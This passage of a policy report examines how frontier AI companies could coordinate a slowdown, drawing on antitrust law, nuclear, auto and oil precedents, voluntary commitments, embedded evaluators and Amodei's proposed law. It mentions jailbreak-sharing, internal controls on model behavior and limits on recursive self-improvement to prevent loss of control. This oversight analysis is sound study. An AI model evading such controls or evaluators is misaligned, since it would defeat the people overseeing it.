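If someone sues, the company has to prove that it acted within the terms of an approved agreement and that the government actively supervised it. The company loses the defense if the other side shows that its purpose was to violate antitrust law. Unlike federal guidance, the defense also works against private plaintiffs and state attorneys general, even when they sue under state antitrust law.

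The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) let makers and distributors of medical supplies plan production together and divide scarce goods among the places that needed them. Without protection, competitors who divided customers this way would face serious legal risk. FEMA made the final decisions about what the companies did. Companies generally sent their sensitive data to FEMA, which was supposed to combine it and remove names before sharing it, so that companies wouldn't learn one another's plans.

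All this took months, even in an emergency. FEMA announced its first public meeting on 12 May 2020 and published the agreement on 17 August. The companies could not act under it until FEMA activated a more detailed plan of action. The notice of the first such plan, for protective equipment, appeared in the Federal Register (2020) on 8 December, almost seven months after the process began and nine months after the country went into lockdown.

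The newest voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act is for nuclear fuel. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to seek such agreements with nuclear companies. The companies first met that October, and the Justice Department's finding appeared in the Federal Register (2025) in December. According to the department's April 2026 announcement, *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary*, the aim is to expand the domestic fuel supply, from mining and enrichment to recycling.

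A president could try to use section 708 for an AI slowdown without waiting for Congress. The law requires a threat to the national defense and an agreement that helps to meet it, but it does not require the companies to produce more. An administration could argue that AI agents that can break into almost any network are such a threat. If an attack had already destroyed or degraded critical infrastructure, the president could also waive the ten-day consultation in step 2. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* lists the antitrust protection among the few permanent parts.

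But officials have used section 708 to increase supplies of goods such as tanks, masks and uranium. The FTC describes the section's purpose as solving production and distribution problems, and gives the example of making ships available to the military. A company that relied on section 708 to join a slowdown would be the first to test whether a court accepted that use, and it would have the burden of proof.

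Section 708 also lets companies cooperate but gives them little reason to trust one another. Under the pandemic agreement, any company could leave with 15 days' notice. That did little harm because the remaining companies could keep delivering masks. In an AI slowdown, a company could give notice and start a large training run 15 days later. Officials could write a longer notice period into an AI agreement, such as the two years that Sematech required of its members. But a notice period would not help if the administration cancelled the agreement itself.

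### Sharing safety knowledge

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise one another's standards. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. The chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers at an annual meeting. The executives believed that one more accident anywhere could end the whole industry, which is why Joseph Rees titled his book, the standard study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

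That belief gave each company a selfish reason to care about its competitors' safety. The plants' mutual insurer adds a financial incentive by requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reinforces both incentives because it can close a plant.

INPO needed that backing at least once. Its inspectors had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked only after the shutdown, when INPO's president told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate. The company's top two executives soon left.

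The average American nuclear reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident.

Embedded evaluators at AI companies resemble INPO's inspectors, but the two industries have different incentives. In 1979 most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that charged regulated prices, so they could recover the cost of safety from customers who could not switch suppliers. They also lost few sales to rivals by sharing what they knew. Safety made them more productive too, because a reactor that rarely breaks down generates more electricity to sell. American plants went from running at under 60% of capacity around 1980 to about 90% twenty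 years later. INPO never had to ask its members to sell less. AI companies could copy its methods for incident reports and inspections, where safer practices are mostly also profitable, but those methods have never been tried on a company that would lose its market position by complying.

### The smog case

The carmakers' joint work on air pollution is the main warning against trusting an industry to cooperate on safety unsupervised. By the early 1950s scientists had traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust. American carmakers began working on the problem together, and in July 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. This looked public-spirited, because no company could charge the others for a vital invention and they would not all have to repeat the same research. Time reported that the federal government had encouraged them to work together.

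In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that the companies had used their cooperation to delay pollution controls since as early as 1953. According to the complaint, they had agreed not to compete over who could clean up exhaust first, and to install devices only on dates they all accepted.

California's experience lends some support to the charge. The carmakers had told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from outside suppliers, so its law would require controls on 1966 models. The carmakers soon announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

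No court ever decided whether the government was right. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, as the judge recounted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). After eight months of negotiation, the companies accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. Los Angeles County, New York and several other governments tried to block the deal because a trial or an admission would have helped them win triple damages. The judge refused to let them join the case, but he preserved the grand jury's evidence so that they could ask for it later. In 1970, 15 states brought their own suit, *State of Washington v. General Motors Corporation*, directly to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear it.

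The decree banned the companies from exchanging confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). By then the Justice Department had agreed to let the decree lapse, but the judge withdrew his approval because the department had not published the required explanation of how the lapse would affect competition. The court replaced the decree with the narrower, five-year *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). It allowed the companies to do lawful joint research and send regulators joint statements, but they still could not agree to delay installing a device or to withhold their individual views from regulators.

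Those two bans address what made the arrangement harmful. When companies compete, the first to adopt a safeguard proves that it is possible, and a regulator can then demand it from the rest. If they promise to wait for one another, no company proves this. AI companies could do the same by agreeing that none would admit outside inspectors, or publish a certain kind of test result, until all were ready. Under such a pact, OpenAI would have had no commitment from Anthropic to match in September 2026.

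An AI slowdown would aim to delay the dangerous product instead of the device that makes it safer. But executives who meet to discuss delaying the product can easily begin to discuss delaying safeguards, particularly if the safeguards are expensive. An exemption for AI companies should therefore copy both bans from the 1982 judgment. A company should always be free to be more careful than the pact requires, and to tell the government that the pact is too weak.

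### Limiting output

In 1933, with prices collapsing in the Great Depression, Congress suspended antitrust law for much of the economy. The National Industrial Recovery Act let each industry write a code of "fair competition", which became binding once President Roosevelt approved it. In return, companies had to accept minimum wages and collective bargaining. Many of the more than 500 codes set minimum prices, and some restricted production. Cotton mills, for example, could run their machines for no more than two 40-hour shifts a week.

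The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian estimated the damage in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004) by comparing a model economy in which companies could collude if they paid high wages with one in which companies competed. In their model, the policies accounted for about 60% of the gap between actual output and its long-run trend during the weak recovery. That figure includes the effect of high wages as well as collusion, and it extends past 1935 because Cole and Ohanian argue that the government kept tolerating collusion after the codes ended. Gauti Eggertsson's *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012) argued instead that the codes helped, because people who expected higher prices had a reason to spend sooner when interest rates were already near zero.

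Neither estimate is a good guide to the economic cost of slowing a single industry. How the codes worked is more relevant. Trade associations wrote most of them and dominated the bodies that ran them, and larger companies often got the terms they wanted. The National Recovery Administration had too few staff to check hundreds of industries. A violation could bring a fine of $500 a day, but prosecutions were rare, and by 1934 many companies were openly ignoring the rules. In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously struck the system down in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, partly because Congress had given the president almost unlimited power to approve whatever an industry proposed. A law that let officials set the pace of AI development would need to state what danger justified a limit and how officials should choose that limit.

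Oil producers had a problem much more like the AI companies'. Under American law, oil belonged to whoever pumped it out, even if it had flowed from under a neighbor's land. A landowner who pumped slowly therefore lost oil to the neighbors. When everyone pumped fast, the underground pressure that pushed the oil to the surface fell, and much of the oil could no longer be recovered. Each producer was better off pumping fast, although together they would have got more oil by slowing down.

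After drillers found the huge East Texas field in 1930, the price of oil there fell from about a dollar a barrel to around ten cents. The Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, gave each well a quota. Producers ignored the quotas, and in August 1931 the governor sent in the National Guard. Smugglers still took "hot oil", produced above quota, across the state line, where Texas had no authority. The Connally Hot Oil Act of February 1935 made it a federal crime to ship such oil between states, punishable by a fine and prison, and allowed the government to confiscate the oil.

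The quotas held until 1972, when demand had grown so much that Texas let its wells run at their full permitted rate. They reduced waste but also kept prices up, because the commission set production to match expected demand. Higher prices attracted foreign oil, and in 1959 Washington limited imports to protect the system. An American limit on AI would be similarly open to Chinese competition, and import limits would be much harder to enforce on models that anyone can download than on oil.

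The oil quotas were enforceable for three reasons that apply only partly to AI. First, inspectors could measure oil in barrels, a fixed unit. They could also measure computing power, but companies keep getting more capability from the same number of chips. Second, oil had to travel through pipelines, railways and ports that officials could watch. Large training runs also need data centers that are hard to hide, but a finished model fits on a few disks. Third, the commission had authority over every well in Texas, including those whose owners opposed the quotas. No American agency has comparable authority over AI developers.

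The state told each oil company how much to pump, just as Congress later told every cigarette company to stop advertising on television. So the oil companies didn't have to trust one another or make any agreement that could violate antitrust law.

In 1935 and 1936, major oil refiners in the Midwest coordinated their purchases of surplus gasoline from smaller refiners to keep it from pushing prices down. They said that federal officials had known about the program and encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held the program illegal per se. It ruled that the officials' approval was no defense, because only Congress could grant immunity and the companies had not used the procedure Congress provided. If AI companies agreed on a slower pace because the White House privately urged them to, they would be in much the same position.

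## Do industry bodies and voluntary commitments hold?

AI companies have mostly kept promises that required little of them and that outsiders could check, such as publishing a safety policy. They have a worse record on promises that were demanding or hard to check. They have made almost no joint promises about speed. The one exception, made in Seoul in 2024, requires a company to stop only if it can't keep its model's risks below limits it set itself.

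### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. Its members fund the Forum, a nonprofit that publishes briefs and technical reports and runs working groups on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the companies' safety policies.

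In March 2025 the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that every member had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); attempts to break into or tamper with models; and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If Anthropic's researchers find a jailbreak that probably works on other companies' models too, they can warn those companies before criminals find it.

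Eleven months later, in *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on questions that could be asked for honest or harmful purposes. The exchanges are confidential and the Forum gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members warn one another or whether they pass on anything embarrassing. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership.

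Sharing is voluntary. The Forum can't inspect a member's models, fine a member or delay a release. Members also can't safely use it to agree on a delay, because of the antitrust risk. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would make such agreements legally safer for some dangers, including AI that humans can no longer reliably oversee or switch off. According to Just Security, companies could agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they notified the Justice Department first. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed danger. The Forum still couldn't make any company take part.

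### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including the reasoning model o3. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models for the other, so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic mostly used long simulated conversations in which a model faced a difficult or high-stakes choice. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI tested how often models invented facts. In one of these tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

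Anthropic published evidence that an OpenAI model was safer than its own, which is a good sign for cooperation between competitors on safety testing. It also argued that no single team can think of every useful test. But both companies were already selling the models they tested, so neither risked delaying a release. Their trust also had limits. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

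### Three rounds of promises

Companies have made three main sets of joint promises to governments.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| American frontier developers missing | xAI | None | None |
| Main promises | Outside testing, information sharing, protection of model weights | A published safety framework with limits on risk | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight |
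| Limit on pace | None | A stop if the company can't keep risks within its own limits | None |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None | None |

In 2023 the seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. Besides those in the table, they promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to set up or join a body for sharing safety standards, and four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later.

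The signatories in Seoul included three Chinese developers, among them Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next international summit, in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. This promise could stop a dangerous project, but each company chooses its own limits and judges whether it has crossed them. A company also has no assurance that its rivals will stop at the same point.

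The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed the summer's hacking incidents. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
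2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Dario Amodei signed it and called it "a start".

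The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" convene them by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

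Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so they need to do little to meet the December deadline. The deadline will be a better test of SpaceX, which owns xAI and has not joined the Forum.

Outsiders also can't check whether companies keep promises that aren't public. In September a coalition urged Trump, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), to release the voluntary framework under which the government reviews new frontier models. The government had kept the framework confidential.

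### How well companies have complied

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, broke the eight promises from 2023 into specific criteria and scored all 16 signatories on what each had disclosed publicly. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters of a model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. These scores probably understate the companies' security, because a company could protect its weights well and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. But they show that the public had little way of knowing whether most companies had kept this promise.

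The Seoul promise to publish a framework was much easier to check. By March 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all among the 20 signatories. The 12 included all five American frontier developers but none of the three Chinese signatories. xAI's framework was still a draft, and the company did not publish a finished version until August.

Companies have found it harder to keep their promises when they were rushing to release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google denied it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, that outside testers had received early versions of o3 and the final release candidate. But TechCrunch's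 *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, one of those testers, complained of having less time than with an earlier model. OpenAI kept its promise of outside testing, but the testers could have found more if it had released the model later.

The Future of Life Institute also publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the three Chinese companies in the index got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The institute favors strict limits on AI, and letter grades depend heavily on the graders' standards, so the ranking is more informative than the grades. The companies with the best grades had also disclosed the most.

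### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could check whether a company keeps promises that outsiders can't monitor. Amodei, quoted by Karpf, called them "the key step for *verifiability*" of any commitment to slow down. The evaluators would test a company's models, examine how it trains them, and report incidents.

For a 2025 review of Anthropic's work, METR worked from outside the company, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

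Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing embedded evaluation. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, including Claude, so it has an indirect interest in Anthropic's success.

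OpenAI followed in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

METR had such access for its first long assessment, when the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or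 as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

The assessment also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. A doubled pace of progress is one of the conditions that bring a model under Anthropic's promises to delay. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might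 already have crossed an early warning threshold.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic was concerned that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern and possibly a good safety reason too, but rivals, who most need proof before they slow down, can't examine the evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what was missing.

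### Do evaluators need penalties behind them?

Karpf objects that evaluators, unlike bank supervisors, have no government penalties behind them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI companies do, the evaluators depend on the people they are judging. If someone else pays them much less than AI engineers earn, he expects them to end up applying for jobs at the companies. He thinks the result would resemble Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

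In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

METR's funding partly addresses Karpf's concern. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR questioned Anthropic's account of its own speed, which is some evidence against capture, but it hasn't yet had to publish a finding that would stop a profitable release. The auditors that companies hire under the accord may be less independent, because the accord doesn't bar the companies from paying them.

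Bank supervision shows that the power to punish is not enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve later concluded that its supervisors had seen serious problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Evaluators whose findings carried no penalties would have even less influence over an AI company that chose to ignore them.

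There is still a good case for starting before penalties exist. Congress can't sensibly penalize companies for going too fast until someone knows how to measure their speed, and METR has begun working that out. If the companies are in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if the others did, evidence that the others had slowed could be enough without penalties. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell the public that both had slowed without either seeing the other's secrets. If METR found that a company had broken a public promise, regulators could treat the promise as deceptive. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the agency could already be much more aggressive toward AI companies.

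Current methods are too imprecise to verify a small slowdown, however. METR estimated from benchmarks that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If Anthropic kept a promise to slow down by a fifth, its pace would fall to about 1.5 times the old rate, still inside that interval. METR could check a limit on research computing much more easily, because it can count chips and hours.

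Reports also need to come quickly. METR published this one twelve weeks after it started work. By the earlier calculation from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that cheated unnoticed for twelve weeks would gain about six weeks of extra lead, twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI on Epoch AI's September scores. Weekly reports would cut that gain to a few days.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

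Companies have best kept the promises that required little effort and that other companies were also making. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, and a company that doesn't publish one looks careless next to its rivals. Sharing jailbreaks even helps the company that shares them, because it learns what other companies have found in return.

Companies have been worse at keeping expensive promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that research on controlling superintelligent AI would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research never received close to that share, and OpenAI had already disbanded the team. Outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because it never explained how it would count the computing power.

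The Seoul commitments' promise to stop has also weakened. It made no exception for companies whose competitors were careless, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since written policies that take competitors' behavior into account. A rival would be unwise to rely on the promise, although it would be hard to prove that any of the three broke it, since each sets its own limits.

The promises that are easiest to keep are usually also the easiest to check, so this record can't show whether companies break promises more because they are hard to keep or because they are hard to check. Evaluators embedded in the companies help to separate these two causes, because they make hard-to-keep promises easier to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have given up some secrecy by letting such evaluators in, but neither has yet given them a promise to slow down that they could verify.

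## Can uniform safety rules remove the penalty for caution?

A law that slows every frontier developer at once can remove most of the penalty for caution among the companies it covers, as long as they expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it. No American or European law does this yet. California, New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure. The European Union can also test models and keep them off its market, but it does not limit how fast companies develop them.

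### How large the penalty has to be

In the earlier payoff table, two companies get 8 each if both slow down and 5 each if both race. A company that races alone gets 10, and its cautious rival gets 2. Suppose a law requires both to slow down, and a company that races anyway expects a penalty of *P*. A company that races then gets 10 − *P* if its rival slows down and 5 − *P* if its rival also races.

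| Expected penalty | If the rival slows down | If the rival races | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2 | Racing is better | Racing is better | Nothing changes |
| Between 2 and 3 | Slowing is better | Racing is better | Slowing together is stable, but only with trust |
| Above 3 | Slowing is better | Slowing is better | Both slow down |

A law with a penalty above 3 works as a commitment device, so a company no longer has to trust its rival or guess what that rival will do. The company can also sensibly want a law that restricts it, because the same law restricts all its competitors.

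A smaller penalty can still help. If the penalty *P* is between 2 and 3, a company does better by slowing down when it thinks the chance that its rival will slow down is above 3 − *P*. That threshold is 50% at a penalty of 2.5 and 10% at 2.9.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. To bring the expected penalty above 3, the fine has to exceed 6 if regulators catch half of all violations, 30 if they catch a tenth, and about 3.3 if they catch nine in ten. More inspection can therefore reduce the need for very large fines, which matters because a company can't pay more than it has. The penalty also has to come quickly, because a company that expects to win the whole market within a year will not worry much about a court case that takes five years.

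By the earlier estimate, a one-month delay could cost Anthropic between $3 billion and $14 billion in revenue over a year. If a company could gain that much by ignoring a one-month limit, and regulators caught half of all violations, the fine would have to be between $6 billion and $28 billion to offset the gain.

A legal duty also removes most of the antitrust problem described earlier. Some risk remains if the statute is vague and the companies meet privately to decide what it means.

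### Disclosure, testing and pace

Safety rules can require companies to disclose what they are doing, to test a model before releasing it, or to develop models more slowly. Disclosure takes hardly any time. A testing rule delays a model's release, but the company can train its next model while it waits. If every American company had to spend 30 days testing each model, the best public models would arrive 30 days later than they otherwise would, but they would improve at the same speed as before. Only a limit on the pace of development directly spends a national lead, because the delay keeps growing for as long as the limit lasts.

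| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
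| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties normally starting at 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois followed California and New York by passing SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei describes all three laws as transparency legislation, which he thinks was the right approach while nobody knew what form the dangers would take.

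At its current run rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes, so the state fines are far too small to enforce a slowdown. They may be enough to enforce rules that cost little to obey, particularly since a company that broke those rules would also get bad publicity.

California's law turns some voluntary promises into legal ones, because the state can fine a large developer that violates its own safety framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and explains it. The law therefore penalizes a company for breaking a promise to pause, but not for withdrawing the promise beforehand, as Anthropic did in February.

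The European fine is more serious. At Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be about $2.4 billion, still less than the low estimate of what a month's delay would cost. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Europe supplied a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, losing those sales would cost about $1.4 billion a month, so a two-month sales ban would cost more than the largest fine.

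The American government has been reviewing new models under a framework it has not published. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. A rule that companies can't read is a poor way to commit them all to caution, because none of them can tell whether its rivals face the same rule.

### Amodei's five principles

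On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describe them:

1. Risk assessment. A company assesses the dangers every time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. It also discloses serious incidents.
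2. Testing and auditing. A government agency, or private testers it licenses, checks models for dangers such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a release or a training run, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
3. Embedded evaluators. The law requires every frontier developer to admit them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
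5. Pacing. An agency sets capability thresholds, and no company can train or deploy a model beyond a threshold until its safety and security measures match.

The first three mostly extend existing kinds of rule to models that no customer has seen. The last two would limit pace. Parekh thinks the second and fifth together come close to a licence to train, which he calls the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

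For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered a cap on the computing power that companies use for research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Unlike a cap, a threshold also gives the slowdown a natural end, but regulators would find it much harder to enforce. An inspector can count chips, whereas two reasonable tests of the same model can give quite different results, and a company near a threshold would have good reason to argue for the lower result. In the payoff table, a vague threshold lowers the chance that a violation leads to a fine.

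OpenAI's leaders published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would be raised only as safeguards are shown to work. But Parekh notes that they name no government role, waiting period or enforcement. A company that broke the limits would therefore expect no penalty, so the plan works only if the companies already trust one another.

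### What the speed limit would do

The speed limit is the most specific of the five principles. Amodei suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), which an agency could lengthen substantially. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

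Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh says safety and security staff can use the model immediately. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next models from November until January, a delay of six weeks or more. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. According to Constantin, no incident caused the delay.

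Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept under a law that covered everyone. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition limits its caution, although Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may grow longer.

Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, finds the offer absurdly small. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can control, a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. The same calculation for the proposed law gives 12 to 18 months.

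Both figures are probably too high because they assume that research stops during the wait, but the company would continue with its previous model. METR's best guess was that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model speeds up research 1.8 times and the one before it 1.5 times. In a 75-day wait, the company would do work that would take 62.5 days with the new model, so it would lose 12.5 days. Over six generations it would lose 75 days, or about two weeks with Anthropic's 14-day version.

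The loss grows as AI takes over more of the research. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a company that waited 75 days to use it would lose more than 37 days of progress. If the new model could do all the research alone and the old one could not, the company would lose nearly all 75. The limit would thus be mild at first and strict when Amodei thinks a company would be in most danger of losing control.

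Lawmakers would have to decide which model a new one must be "significantly" more capable than to trigger a wait. If the comparison is with the best model anyone has built, only the first company to reach a new level has to wait. Suppose the wait is 75 days, and Anthropic reaches that level three weeks before OpenAI. OpenAI could then use its model for research 54 days before Anthropic could, so both companies would have a reason to come second. If the rule instead compares each company's new model with its own previous one, both wait and the leader keeps its place. This second version is fairer to the leader and easier to predict, but it does less to help smaller companies catch up.

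Evaluators inside a company could check compliance fairly easily, since its computer logs record which model its researchers used. They would have more trouble deciding which research counts, because getting a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more capable. A company could also avoid the limit by training many models, each only slightly better than the last, unless the law counted their improvements together.

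### Congress and the states

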